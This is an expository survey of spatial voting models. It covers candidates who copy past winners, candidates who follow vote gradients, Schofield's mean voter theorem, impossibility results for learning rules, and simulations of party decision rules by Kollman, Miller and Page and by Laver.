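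Any starting value below one half shrinks to zero. From 0.4, the bound falls to 0.364, then 0.321, 0.274 and 0.226. The true share falls faster, because the list omits some central wins, such as when a candidate at 0.5 beats rivals at 0.05 and 0.95.

With four candidates, a similar list of arrangements shows only that the outer share cannot grow. The proof that it shrinks uses one more arrangement, with three candidates crowded just to one side of the centre and an outer candidate on the other side. This arrangement is rare, so the proof guarantees only a slow decline. For an even start and x = 0.4, the outer share falls by at least 0.015 per cent per generation, and at that rate it would take about 4,700 generations to halve. Convergence in the simulations is much faster, though still slower than with two or three candidates.

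### Why five candidates do not converge

If all the candidates stand between 1/4 and 3/4, any candidate with a rival on each side gets half the distance between those rivals, which is less than a quarter of the vote. The leftmost candidate gets more than a quarter from the voters further left alone, and the rightmost does the same on the right, so only these two can win.

If the population were converging to the centre, almost all candidates would eventually be in this range. Consider the quarter of them who stand furthest left and the quarter who stand furthest right. Whenever an election includes someone from each of these groups, both outermost candidates belong to the groups, and so does the winner. With five candidates, the probability of this is

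1 − 2(3/4)⁵ + (1/2)⁵ ≈ 56 per cent.

The outer half of the candidates therefore produces more than half of the winners, and the next generation is no more concentrated at the centre by this measure. The full proof allows a few candidates outside the range, up to about 0.26 per cent on each side when k is 5. The probability rises with more candidates, but with four it is only 43 per cent, so the argument fails.

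The density at the exact centre shows the same break. If all candidates start between 1/4 and 3/4, a candidate at 0.5 wins only when all the rivals are on one side, which has probability (1/2)^(k−2). The update rule then multiplies the density at 0.5 by k(1/2)^(k−2) each generation.

| Candidates (k) | Chance of not being flanked at 0.5 | Factor per generation | Density after ten generations, if it starts at 1 |
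|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 58 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1/8 | 5/8 | 0.009 |
| 6 | 1/16 | 3/8 | 0.00005 |

Each extra candidate halves the chance of not being flanked, while the break-even chance, 1/k, falls more slowly. With four candidates the two chances are equal, so the density at 0.5 never changes. The candidates still converge to the centre because the winners pile up in two peaks, one on each side of 0.5, that move ever closer together.

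When there are five or more candidates, all starting between 1/4 and 3/4, and more than 17.2 per cent of them start to the left of some point in the left half, the share to the left of that point eventually grows to one half. If the starting positions are evenly spread over this range, the stretch from 0.34 to 0.66 empties out. Copying cannot take candidates to positions where nobody started, so they end up between 0.25 and 0.34 or between 0.66 and 0.75. For more general starting distributions, there is no theorem about where five or more candidates end up.

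### What happens in the simulations

Tomlinson and colleagues simulated 200 generations of 100,000 elections each, starting with candidates spread evenly, and ran the simulation 50 times for each number of candidates. With two or three candidates per election, positions converged quickly on the centre, and with four they converged slowly. With five, they formed two clusters, near 1/4 and 3/4. The main pattern was the same with only 50 elections per generation.

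The vote-share formula suggests why the clusters form there. Suppose there are two tight groups at x and 1 − x, and an election includes at least two candidates from each. The outermost candidate in each group gets about x of the vote, and the innermost gets about 1/2 − x. If x is above 1/4, the outermost candidates do better and the groups move apart. If x is below 1/4, the innermost do better and the groups move closer together.

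This also helps explain why four candidates behave differently. Both groups have at least two candidates in 62.5 per cent of five-candidate elections, but only 37.5 per cent of four-candidate ones. When all the candidates come from the same group, the one nearest the centre wins, and this happens in 6.25 per cent of elections with five candidates and 12.5 per cent of those with four. So with four candidates, the outward pressure is weaker and the inward pressure is stronger.

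Results are less regular with more than five candidates. A finite sample of elections is never perfectly symmetric, and small imbalances can grow. To counter this, the authors move each copied position to its mirror image with probability one half. With this correction, six and seven candidates also tend to form two clusters. Eight appear to form four, which the authors call mysterious, and the other large fields they tried, up to 50, tend towards two. Without the correction, runs with six or more candidates can produce quite different results. Real elections have no such correction, so the forecast of two clusters is much firmer for five candidates than for more.

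### Equilibria and starting points

In a symmetric mixed equilibrium, no position does better than the ones candidates are using. A fixed point of copying requires only that no position *already in use* does better than the others in use. Every symmetric mixed equilibrium is therefore a fixed point, provided that candidates in the game want to win, since winning positions are the ones that get copied.

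Shaked's three-candidate equilibrium, with positions spread evenly between 1/4 and 3/4, does not meet this condition, because his candidates maximise votes. A candidate at 0.5 wins half the elections, since the two rivals are on the same side half the time. If candidates copied winners starting from these positions, the density at the centre would grow by half in each generation and everyone would end up there. Ewerhart's M-shaped equilibria for larger fields are also based on vote shares, so they do not predict where candidates who copy winners would end up.

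The equilibrium with all candidates at 0.5 under left–right tie-breaking is strict, so any candidate who moves away does worse. *The long-run behavior of the stochastic replicator dynamics* notes that in the standard theory, which assumes a finite number of strategies, a strict equilibrium is always stable under replicator dynamics. But with five or more candidates, copying past winners never converges to this equilibrium from a symmetric initial distribution without point masses.

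Here, however, candidates can choose any point on a line. Oechssler and Riedel (2001), in *Evolutionary dynamics on infinite strategy spaces*, show that even strict equilibria may be unstable when there are infinitely many strategies. Stability depends largely on which populations count as close to the equilibrium. One measure of distance depends only on how many candidates have left their exact positions, so a population in which everybody has moved to 0.5001 is as far away as possible. Hingu, Mallikarjuna Rao and Shaiju (2016), in *Evolutionary Stability of Polymorphic Population States in Continuous Games*, use this measure for two-player games. They prove that a population at finitely many points is stable if its members do better against every nearby population than that population does against itself. But every nearby population must already have someone at each of those points, since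 replicator dynamics cannot introduce a new position.

Under a different measure, 0.5001 is almost the same as 0.5. Oechssler and Riedel, in *On the Dynamic Foundation of Evolutionary Stability in Continuous Models*, found that none of the static stability conditions then in use guarantees stability under this measure.

The theorem that copying does reach the centre if enough candidates start at exactly 0.5 has a short proof. Tomlinson and colleagues let a share p of candidates start there under left–right tie-breaking. If at least k − 1 of the k candidates in an election are there, one of them wins. The share in the next generation is therefore at least

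p^k + kp^(k−1)(1 − p).

If p is high enough, this is larger than p, so the share keeps growing. The formula gives a threshold of 87 per cent for five candidates, as mentioned earlier, about 92 per cent for six and 97 per cent for ten.

The equilibria in which candidates choose between x and 1 − x with equal probability behave similarly. With five candidates, a newcomer between the two points wins one time in eight, compared with one in five for the others, so rare newcomers die out. If the two points start with equal shares that together make up just over 94 per cent of candidates, the paper's bound guarantees convergence to this equilibrium. This holds for every x between 1/4 and 1/2, so copying has infinitely many possible end states once point masses are allowed.

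The paper concludes that such equilibria often have tiny basins of attraction and are unlikely to matter in practice. With a finite number of strategies, one can measure a basin by picking starting states at random and calculating how often the process reaches each fixed point, as *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (2014) does. It is not obvious how to measure a basin here, because there is no equally natural way to pick a random distribution over a line. Calling the basins tiny is therefore a judgment about which starting distributions are realistic.

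The view that the tie-breaking rule doesn't matter is less secure than it looks, because exact copying puts many candidates at the same position in any finite population. With two candidates and 100,000 elections per generation, almost every winner after about 20 generations stands exactly where the most central of the original candidates stood. Elections with more candidates also lose positions over time, since no new ones appear. Ties then become common, and the rule for breaking them can matter. Small copying errors would separate the candidates again, so the authors' conclusion is more convincing for candidates who copy imperfectly.

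### How robust the pattern is

The authors claim that the pattern, with up to four candidates at the centre and five or more away from it, survives many changes to the model. Theorems support this claim for one change, in which a small fraction ε of candidates choose their positions uniformly at random. With up to four candidates, the population still gets arbitrarily close to the centre if ε is small enough, but with five or more it does not. Random candidates also fill any gap around 0.5 that pure copying would leave empty forever.

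How small ε must be depends on the number of candidates. With two candidates and ε at 1 per cent, fewer than one winner in 10,000 falls outside the interval from 0.4 to 0.6. With three, the theorem allows at most 3 per cent outside. With four, it guarantees less than 1 per cent on each side of the interval only if about three candidates in a million or fewer choose at random. The simulations suggest that this condition is far stricter than necessary, since the usual pattern appears for four candidates with ε at 1 per cent.

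The other changes have only simulations behind them:

- Voters may be concentrated in the middle, at the two ends or in two separate camps. When they are concentrated in the middle, the two clusters that five candidates form are much closer together.
- Candidates may copy winners from the last two or three generations instead of only the latest.
- The number of candidates may vary between elections. The population goes to the centre if most elections have fewer than five and splits if most have five or more.

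None of these changes alters the idea of copying a winner fairly accurately. Two changes that do alter it also change the result.

The first is to copy either the winner or the runner-up, with equal probability, which splits three or four candidates into two camps. This happens because, by the lemma about outermost candidates, the two outermost candidates always take the first two places if everyone starts between 1/4 and 3/4. A candidate at 0.5 comes third or lower with rivals on both sides and first otherwise, so nobody at 0.5 is ever the runner-up. Half of the copying therefore adds no candidates at the centre, and the factor that multiplies the density there halves, from 3/2 to 3/4 with three candidates and from 1 to 1/2 with four. With three candidates, the density at the centre falls if more than a third of them copy runners-up.

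This limit is serious because candidates might well see a close second place in a crowded race as a success worth copying. If candidates copy any of the top three, the population does not appear to settle even on a few points.

The second change is to add a large, normally distributed error to each copied position. The usual pattern holds when the error's standard deviation is about 0.07, but at 0.1 six candidates form a single cluster at the centre. At that level, a copied platform is on average 0.08 away from the original, about a third of the distance between 1/4 and the centre.

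Rules other than copying can reverse the result. *The Principle of Minimum Differentiation Revisited* (Hanaki, Tanimura and Vriend, 2017) simulates three to eight players who want votes and can stand at any of 3,001 points on a line. In each period, all the players move at once. Each takes the best position against the others' previous positions, except one time in 1,000, when the player moves at random. With five players, the average distance from the centre was at most 1 per cent of the line in 90 per cent of periods. With eight, it was at most 7 per cent.

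These players also split into two groups that move outwards, because each player wants to be just outside the others. But they are indifferent between the groups, so sooner or later they all happen to choose the same side and then return to the centre together. In the copying model, an election whose candidates all come from one side has little effect, because thousands of other elections take place at the same time.

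Hehenkamp and Wambach (2010), in *Survival at the center*, also find that firms in an evolutionary model of product competition move to the centre on every dimension of the product. In *A computational model of spatial politics*, however, parties move outwards with as few as three parties, because those in the middle jump over the outer ones. So the break between four and five candidates comes from copying plurality winners and does not occur under other adaptive rules.

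### What the model leaves out

The theorems for three or more candidates assume that the candidates' starting positions are symmetric and that voters are evenly spread. With two candidates, the starting positions need not be symmetric, because the candidate nearer 0.5 wins. The simulations also use other voter distributions, but these are all symmetric, and each simulation uses the same distribution in every election. In reality, a candidate in a left-wing district who copied a winner from a right-wing district would probably lose.

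The model also has only one policy dimension, and the authors leave others for later work. The outcome may be quite different in two dimensions. When parties search locally in *A computational model of spatial politics*, two parties still meet in the middle, but larger numbers end up on a ring around it, and the ring widens as parties are added.

Even where the theorems apply, they describe a large population of elections. With five candidates, they predict that about half of all winners will be on the left and half on the right, but not who will win a particular contest or how one party will move over time. The authors expect similar results for individual candidates who learn by trial and error, because the economists Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin showed in 1997 that some kinds of individual learning behave like replicator dynamics. The authors have not shown this for elections, and whether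 real parties copy winners at all is a separate empirical question.

Tomlinson and colleagues suggest that their two clusters offer a plausible mechanism for Duverger's Law, the observation that plurality rule tends to produce two-party systems. But the clusters appear only when at least five candidates run in each election, so candidates from the same cluster regularly run against each other. If each cluster became a party and nominated one candidate, every election would have two candidates. Their theorem implies that the two parties would then converge to the centre, as long as a few candidates still chose their positions at random.

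## Candidates who move step by step towards more votes

A candidate who follows the polls moves a little in whichever direction gains votes, then checks again. Unlike a candidate who copies, this one can reach positions that no past winner has held. In Miller and Stadler's model, two parties that move this way under probabilistic voting converge to the average voter position. With three or more candidates, gradient dynamics may lead them away from the average even when it is a Nash equilibrium for all of them to stand there.

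### A smooth rule for dividing votes

Lovett and Fu (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of the Influencer's Game in Resource Landscapes*, study candidates who maximise their vote when support falls off smoothly with distance. A candidate at x has influence exp(−(b − x)²/2σ²) on a voter at b, and candidate i's share of that voter is i's influence divided by everyone's:

G_i = exp(−(b − x_i)²/2σ²) / Σ_j exp(−(b − x_j)²/2σ²).

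We can read this share as the probability that the voter chooses i. The parameter σ is the candidates' reach. At σ = 0.2, a voter at 0.2 chooses candidates at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 with probabilities of 72, 27 and 1 per cent. If the reach is much longer, all three probabilities approach one third, and if it is much shorter, almost everyone votes for the nearest candidate, as in the standard model.

### Two tests for standing together

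A candidate at x who moves slightly to the right gains votes at a rate equal to the average, over all voters, of

G(1 − G)(b − x)/σ².

Each voter pulls the candidate towards b, and the pull is stronger when G is closer to one half. If all k candidates stand at the same point, G is 1/k for every voter, and the pulls cancel only if that point is the mean. So all candidates at the mean is always a fixed point. Lovett and Fu prove that it is stable if

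σ² > (k − 2)/(k − 1) × V,

where V is the variance of voters' positions, and unstable if σ² is smaller than this.

A Nash equilibrium has to meet a weaker condition, that no single candidate gains by a small move. Lovett and Fu do not give the threshold for this, but it can be derived from their share rule. With every rival at the mean, the second derivative of a candidate's vote is

(k − 1)/k² × [(k − 2)V/(kσ⁴) − 1/σ²].

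This is negative, so that a small move alone loses votes, if

σ² > (k − 2)/k × V.

The two conditions differ because rivals react. If one candidate moves right by a small distance δ, the slope of each rival's vote changes by −(k − 2)Vδ/(k³σ⁴), which gives the rivals a reason to move left. The mover has taken some of their voters on the right and given up some on the left. With three or more candidates, shares start below one half, so voters on the left, where the rivals' shares have risen, now respond more strongly when a rival moves towards them. With two candidates, shares start at exactly one half, where a small change in share barely affects this response, so the effect disappears. Subtracting the effect from the second derivative gives the rate at which a gap between two candidates grows, and setting that rate to zero gives Lovett and Fu's threshold.

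The thresholds for σ, in standard deviations of voters' positions, are as follows.

| Candidates (k) | A small move alone gains votes if σ is below | A small joint disturbance grows if σ is below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Never | Never |
| 3 | 0.577 | 0.707 |
| 4 | 0.707 | 0.816 |
| 6 | 0.816 | 0.894 |
| 10 | 0.894 | 0.943 |

Between the two thresholds, no candidate can gain votes by making a small move alone, but the candidates still drift apart. Suppose three candidates stand at the mean, V is 1 and σ² is 0.4, and one of them is moved slightly to the right. That candidate starts to move back, but the other two move left two and a half times as fast. After covering about 4 per cent of the distance back, the first candidate turns round, because the rivals' move has made it possible to gain votes by going right, and the gap keeps widening.

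Whether the shared position is stable doesn't depend on how fast the candidates adjust relative to one another, because any two candidates there affect each other's slopes equally. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (2018) finds the same problem more generally, showing that in many games, players who start at random positions and follow gradients almost surely miss some of the Nash equilibria.

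### What happens as reach falls

Lovett and Fu's main example has three candidates and two equal camps of voters, centred on 0.25 and 0.75, each with a standard deviation of about 0.1. The whole electorate has a standard deviation of about 0.267, so the thresholds for σ are 0.189 and 0.154. They ran the gradient dynamics from 10,000 random starting positions at each of four values of σ. The last column below comes from the derivation above and from calculating the votes for larger moves.

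| Reach (σ) | Where the candidates end up | All three at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Together at 0.5, in every run | Nash equilibrium, stable |
| 0.18 | At three separate positions, in every run | Nash equilibrium, unstable |
| 0.125 | In a cycle, in 97% of runs | Not an equilibrium |
| 0.05 | Two near one camp and one near the other, in every run | Not an equilibrium |

At σ = 0.18, a candidate who moves alone from 0.5 to 0.6 falls from 33.3 to about 32.5 per cent of the vote, and longer moves lose more votes. It is therefore a Nash equilibrium for all three candidates to stand at 0.5, yet none of the 10,000 runs ended there. By the same share rule, the separate positions are roughly 0.41, 0.50 and 0.59. The middle candidate gets about 31 per cent, less than if all three had stayed together, but cannot make the others return to 0.5.

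Lovett and Fu state that a symmetric Nash equilibrium exists at every σ. This is wrong below the lower threshold, where placing all candidates at the mean gives only a stationary point. At σ = 0.125, a candidate who moves alone from 0.5 to 0.6 increases their vote share from 33.3 to about 35.5 per cent. Their existence theorem assumes that a candidate's influence on each voter has a single peak. But a candidate's total vote is a sum over many voters, and it can dip in the middle even when each influence has a single peak. Since the mean is the only shared position that is a fixed point, no symmetric pure equilibrium exists below the lower threshold. The error doesn't affect the stability threshold or the simulations, which need only a stationary point.

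When σ falls below 0.158, the three separate positions also become unstable, and the candidates begin to chase one another in a limit cycle, a loop that repeats indefinitely. This can happen because each candidate is trying to increase their own vote share, which also changes whenever a rival moves. If every candidate's move increased the same quantity, they could never return to where they began.

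At still lower values of σ, the cycle is replaced by a split in which two candidates are near one camp and share about half the vote, while the third gets the other half. Lovett and Fu found the same sequence of patterns when they replaced gradient dynamics with Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which each candidate saw only their own position, but the candidates separated at a slightly lower σ, about 0.169.

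With six candidates, the outcome also depends on where they start. At σ = 0.10, about 40 per cent of 20,000 random starts led to three candidates near each camp, and the rest led to four near one camp and two near the other. In a four-and-two split, each group gets about half the vote, so the four candidates get about 12.5 per cent each. One of them could get about 16.7 per cent by jumping to the smaller group, so the split is not a Nash equilibrium. It is a local equilibrium, because candidates who move in small steps would lose votes at the positions in between and so stay where they are.

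### Schofield's mean voter theorem

Political scientists can estimate something close to σ from surveys, because the influencer's game has nearly the same form as a standard statistical model of vote choice. Schofield (2007), in *The Mean Voter Theorem*, used such a model to ask when vote-maximising parties will all stand at the mean. In the notation of Gallego and Schofield (2013), in *The Convergence Coefficient across Political Systems*, voter i at x_i gets the following utility from party j at z_j:

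u_ij = λ_j − β‖x_i − z_j‖² + ε_ij.

Here λ_j is party j's valence, its general appeal apart from policy. β is how much voters care about policy distance, ‖x_i − z_j‖ is the straight-line distance between voter i and party j, and ε_ij is a random personal taste. Voters choose the party that gives them the most utility. With the distribution that Schofield assumes for tastes, the probability of choosing party j is exp(λ_j − β‖x_i − z_j‖²) divided by the sum of the same expression over all parties. If the valences are equal, this is Lovett and Fu's share rule with β = 1/(2σ²).

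The theorem rests on a convergence coefficient,

c = 2β(1 − 2ρ₁)V,

where V is the variance of voters' positions, added up over all policy dimensions, and ρ₁ is the vote share of the lowest-valence party when every party stands at the mean. With w policy dimensions, c < w is necessary for the mean to be a strict local equilibrium. In two dimensions, c < 1 is sufficient.

The party with the lowest valence has the most to gain by leaving the mean, where it competes with stronger rivals for the same voters. By moving away, it can gain more from voters on one side than it loses on the other. If three parties at the mean have equal valence, each has a share of 1/3. If two of them have a valence of 1 and the third has 0, the third party's share is 1/(1 + 2e), or about 16 per cent, and c roughly doubles. Schofield and Ozdemir (2008), in *Political Bargaining under Democracy and Autocracy*, estimate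 c at 3.88 for Israel's 1996 election, well above the limit of 2.

When c lies between 1 and w, it doesn't determine by itself whether the mean is an equilibrium. Suppose voters' positions have a variance of 1 on one issue and 0.2 on another, with no correlation, and 2β(1 − 2ρ₁) is 1.1. Then c is 1.32, below the necessary limit of 2. But on the first issue, 1.1 × 1 exceeds 1, so the weakest party gains by moving along it, and the mean is not an equilibrium. The complete test multiplies 2β(1 − 2ρ₁) by the variance in the direction in which voters differ most and compares the product with 1.

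On a line with equally popular parties, ρ₁ is 1/k, and c < 1 becomes σ² > (k − 2)/k × V. This is the lower of the two thresholds because Schofield's theorem is about whether a party gains by moving alone. Gradient dynamics return to the mean only if c is below 1 − 1/k. Three equally popular parties with c = 0.8 therefore meet Schofield's condition but drift apart after a small joint disturbance.

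Unequal popularity can produce the opposite mismatch. Suppose two parties compete on a line, the weaker gets 10 per cent of the vote when both stand at the mean, and c is 1.6. Schofield's theorem correctly implies that the weaker party gains by moving away alone. But if both parties follow the gradient at the same speed, the same derivative calculation shows that they return to the mean after a small disturbance. When the weaker party moves right, the stronger one follows to take its new voters, which gives the weaker party a reason to turn back. The mean is therefore a stable fixed point but not an equilibrium. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* also finds that gradient-following players can settle at such points.

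This result depends on the parties' relative speeds. For two parties with c above 1, the mean is stable only if the weaker party moves less than (c + 1)/(c − 1) times as readily as the stronger. If c is 1.6, the limit is about 4.3. A weak party with few commitments to existing voters might well exceed this limit, though its speed would be difficult to measure. So a high c shows that the mean is not an equilibrium, but it does not show that parties starting there will separate.

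### Local and global equilibrium

Schofield's theorem and the thresholds above concern small moves, so they can rule out a Nash equilibrium but cannot establish one. This can matter even with two candidates. In the lopsided electorate used earlier, where a share x² of voters is to the left of x, the mean is 0.667 and the median is 0.707. Suppose both candidates stand at the mean and σ is 0.03. A candidate who moves right by less than about 0.0007 loses votes, but one who moves right by 0.01 rises from 50 to about 52.7 per cent. The mean is therefore stable under gradient dynamics but is not a Nash equilibrium, and a candidate with access to ordinary polling would surely notice a gain of that size.

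Researchers have found conditions that rule out such gains from larger moves. Lin, Enelow and Dorussen (1999), in *Equilibrium in Multicandidate Probabilistic Spatial Voting*, show that if voters' choices are uncertain enough, each candidate's expected vote is a concave function of position. A concave function has no separate peaks, so a candidate who can't gain votes with a small move can't gain them with a large one either. All the candidates can then be in equilibrium at the point with the smallest total distance to voters, which is the mean if distances are squared. Adams (1999), in *Multiparty Spatial Competition with Probabilistic Voting*, proves that if voters care little enough about policy, the platform with the highest total utility for voters is best for each party whatever its rivals do. Parties that compare all platforms would then move there at once, without predicting one another's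 responses.

McKelvey and Patty (1999), in *A Theory of Voting in Large Elections*, obtain a similar result without assuming that voters care little about policy. Their voters consider how likely their own vote is to decide the election. As the electorate grows, that probability approaches zero, so personal liking for a candidate increasingly outweighs policy. The effect is like a longer reach, and in a large enough electorate any number of candidates can be in equilibrium at the point with the highest total utility for voters. The argument assumes that voters discount policy when their vote is unlikely to matter, but still get the same personal satisfaction from voting for a candidate they like. If people vote on policy as readily in large elections as in small ones, this result gives no reason to expect convergence.

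### Why no learning rule works in every game

An adjustment rule is uncoupled if a player's adjustments may depend on everyone's current strategies and on the player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. Gradient dynamics are uncoupled, since candidates need to know only how their own vote changes. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves that no smooth uncoupled rule without randomness or memory converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium.

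One of their examples has three players, each choosing heads or tails. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the only equilibrium, everyone chooses heads with probability 1/2. A slight change to player 3's payoffs moves the equilibrium so that player 1 chooses heads with probability 0.51, say, while the others stay at 1/2. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must adjust player 1's choices in the same way in both. To converge in the altered game, the rule must leave player 1 at 0.51 when the others are at 1/2, so it must also do this in the original game. The same is true of the other two players, and it follows that the rates at which small disturbances grow or shrink add up to zero. The disturbances therefore cannot all shrink, and the equilibrium is not stable in the way the theorem requires.

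Even when players know each other's payoffs, some games have no continuous rule without randomness that always leads players to a Nash equilibrium and keeps them there. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-player game whose equilibria form a closed loop. A rule that always led to equilibrium would have to make the whole space of strategies flow into this loop, which is impossible because the loop has a hole and the space does not.

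Milionis and colleagues define convergence strictly, to exclude rules under which tiny errors could carry players round in a circle. Their paper describes a rule that brings the players to an equilibrium of this game from every starting point but fails the stricter test. The game is also exceptional. For games with only isolated equilibria, they construct a rule that does converge, but it has to compute an equilibrium before heading straight for it, and the computation may take impractically long in large games. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) conjectures that no rule can be both easy to compute and convergent in every game, unless finding equilibria is much easier than computer scientists believe. Settling for approximate equilibria does not always help. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, identifies a family of games in which no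 rule passes the strict test, even if it only has to reach points where no player can gain more than about 0.09 by changing strategy, on a payoff scale from 0 to 1.

These theorems do not apply to rules that involve chance. *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) studies uncoupled rules of this kind, and Milionis and colleagues note that one of them almost certainly reaches an approximate equilibrium. Even choosing strategies at random until they happen to be close enough to an equilibrium works eventually, though it would be impractical for a campaign. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) proves another impossibility result for simple rules in games with three or more players, but shows that simple rules reach pure equilibria in a large class of games.

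The theorems show that each rule fails in some game, but candidates may still reach equilibrium in the influencer's game. After a small disturbance, gradient dynamics return to the mean with two candidates, and with three if σ is above 0.707 standard deviations. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that uncoupled rules can converge in special families of games, such as two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, because each player can work out the opponent's payoffs from their own. Candidates can similarly work out their rivals' payoffs if they know where the voters are and that their rivals also want votes. If σ is between the two thresholds, three candidates who each estimated the mean from a survey and moved there would reach the shared position that gradient dynamics miss.

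## Computer simulations of parties with different decision rules

Most of the theorems so far hold only for two parties or a single policy dimension, and only when all parties adjust in the same way. Simulations can drop all these restrictions at once, but their results may not hold in cases that researchers haven't run.

### Two parties searching over ten issues

With ten issues, two-party elections almost never have a pure equilibrium, and a chain of majority votes can usually lead from any platform to any other. In 1992, Kollman, Miller and Page simulated parties that know voters' views only through polls and search for better platforms instead of calculating the best one. They tried three search methods, got similar results with each, and concluded that the parties' convergence does not depend on how clever they are.

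In a second study, *Political Parties and Electoral Landscapes* (1993, published in a journal in 1998), Kollman, Miller and Page varied the electorate. Each of the 2,501 voters has a favourite among nine positions on every issue, and cares about the issue a lot, a little or not at all. The two parties start with random platforms, out of about 3.5 billion possible ones. In each election the incumbent keeps its platform, while the challenger tests changes to its own on samples of 251 voters and runs on the best version it finds. The winner becomes the next incumbent.

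The challenger searches in one of three ways:

- In hill-climbing, it tests one small random change at a time and keeps each change that polls better.
- In random search, it generates a batch of nearby platforms and picks the best.
- With a genetic algorithm, it keeps a whole population of platforms, copies the better ones more often, swaps parts between them and occasionally alters a position at random.

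In all six kinds of electorate, the winning platform by the fourth election was among the 1 per cent that best matched voters' preferences overall. This standard is less demanding than it sounds, because if voters are evenly spread, a platform that barely meets it is still about 1.6 positions from the median on a typical issue, compared with 2.6 for a platform picked at random. The parties also stayed some distance apart and kept moving around the central region.

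Challengers won almost every time in the first election, but only about a quarter of the time by the tenth. A fully informed challenger would always win, because every incumbent's platform loses to some other platform. Incumbents survive in the simulations because challengers search only near their own platforms, rely on noisy polls, and have limited time.

Kollman and colleagues explain the differences between electorates by picturing each platform's vote against the incumbent as a height in a landscape. If voters care most about issues on which they are moderate, the landscape has one central peak, and parties climb it quickly. If voters care most about issues on which they hold extreme views, there are many small peaks where a party can get stuck. But only the difference between electorates that care most about their moderate views and the others is statistically significant. Kollman and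 colleagues also contradict themselves by measuring a smoother landscape when voters' views are consistent across issues but calling it more rugged in their discussion.

### Laver's four rules

The three search methods differ in skill, but a party using any of them is looking for votes. Laver (2005), in *Policy and the Dynamics of Political Competition*, allowed for other aims. He simulated more than two parties and gave each party one of four rules:

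- A Sticker never moves.
- An Aggregator moves to the average position of its current supporters.
- A Hunter repeats its last move if that move won votes, and otherwise tries a random one.
- A Predator moves towards the largest party.

The code for Laver's later version, in *Party competition Ch7*, specifies how a Hunter moves in two dimensions. Suppose a Hunter takes steps of length 1 and has just moved east from (3, 2) to (4, 2), and its vote has fallen from 24 to 22 per cent. It turns by a random angle between 90 and 270 degrees. If the angle is 150 degrees clockwise, its next step takes it to (3.13, 1.5). If it now has 23 per cent, it counts the move as a success, even though it started with 24, and takes another step in the same direction to (2.27, 1). If it has 22 per cent or less, it turns again. All parties move before the next count, so a Hunter cannot tell whether it gained votes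 through its own move or a rival's.

Aggregators, which move to the average position of their current supporters, can settle where no vote-seeking party would stay. Suppose two of them start at 0.3 and 0.5 on a line from 0 to 1 with evenly spread voters. The left party's supporters lie between 0 and 0.4 and the right party's between 0.4 and 1, so the parties move to 0.2 and 0.7. The boundary is now at 0.45, so they move to 0.225 and 0.725. They converge to 0.25 and 0.75, which minimize the average squared distance to their supporters. Either party could still win more votes by moving inwards.

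Geyer and Mellacher (2024), in *Simulating Party Competition in Dynamic Voter Distributions*, reran Laver's model with 1,000 voters spread evenly over a square. They tried 620 mixes of 2 to 16 parties, with up to four parties using each rule, and ran each mix 100 times for 500 periods. Hunters and Aggregators did about equally well, with Stickers far behind and Predators last. A Predator that reaches the largest party's position splits that party's voters with it, which can let a third party win.

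Geyer and Mellacher's Predator differs slightly from Laver's original. In 2005, Laver's Predators always took a full step, even if it carried them past the target. They would gather around one point and then keep overshooting it, which left a single Predator as the winner. Geyer and Mellacher's Predators stop at the target. The Predators in Laver's later code also stop there, but they pursue the nearest party larger than themselves instead of the largest party overall.

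### The tournament

In *A Tournament of Party Decision Rules*, Fowler and Laver (2008) asked other researchers to submit rules and ran them against one another and Laver's four in long simulations. The base code, from Fowler's (2006) *The Tournament of Party Strategies*, has 1,000 voters, normally distributed in two dimensions. Parties move 20 times per election, and a new party joins at the start of each cycle. A party dies if it gets less than 10 per cent of the vote in two elections in a row.

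According to Good Authority's *a tournament of party strategies*, 16 of the 25 submissions did worse than Sticker. One possible reason is that the surviving Stickers are the ones that happened to start in good places. In the base code, new parties start at positions drawn from the same distribution as the voters, and weak parties soon die.

Kevin Quinn submitted the winning rule, which did better than Hunter, the best of Laver's four rules. A party using Quinn's rule makes only tiny random moves while its vote is above the survival threshold. If its vote falls below the threshold, it moves very close to a randomly chosen party that is above it. For example, if that party has 24 per cent of the vote and the newcomer takes half of its voters, both get 12 per cent and survive. *A Tournament of Party Decision Rules* calls the rule "parasitic" because it relies on the choices of successful parties.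 Parties using the rule recognise one another by the distinctive length of their tiny moves, and avoid attacking one another. Quinn's rule also did best in a second set of simulations, in which rules that had done well were more likely to be used again.

The rule works only if there are other kinds of parties to copy, so if every party used it, a party below the threshold would have none to copy. Fowler and Laver warn that their conclusions depend critically on which rules people submitted. The same caution applies to their more general finding that successful parties tended to stand about one standard deviation from the centre. Parties did worse if they headed for the centre, stood further out, as Aggregators do, or moved a long way between elections.

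### Parties that appear and disappear

Laver and Ernest Sergenti developed the model further in a book published in 2012. The simulation in their seventh chapter starts with one party, and the number of parties then depends on how voters and parties behave. New parties appear at the favourite positions of dissatisfied voters, with a rule picked at random. After each election, every party's fitness becomes

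new fitness = a × old fitness + (1 − a) × vote share,

where a measures how much past results count. If fitness drops below a survival threshold, the party dies, unless only two are left.

Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and a party with a fitness of 0.2 falls to 4 per cent of the vote and stays there. If a is 0.5, its fitness drops to 0.12 and then to 0.08, so it dies after the second election. If a is 0.8, it dies after the fifth. The memory setting a is hard to observe, yet it can determine whether a declining party has time to recover.

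Laver and Sergenti also introduced a fifth rule, Explorer. Between elections, an Explorer tests random positions within a fixed distance of its last platform and adopts the best one if it wins more votes than that platform. Hunters, Predators and Explorers have a comfort threshold, a vote share above which they do not move.

In *Party Competition*, a review of the book, Eguíluz reports that when all parties use the same rule, Aggregators represent voters best if the electorate is symmetric, while in an asymmetric electorate representation improves as the number of Hunters grows. When parties with different rules compete, the success of vote-seeking rules depends critically on settings such as step length and how widely parties explore, so the simulations don't give a general ranking of the rules.

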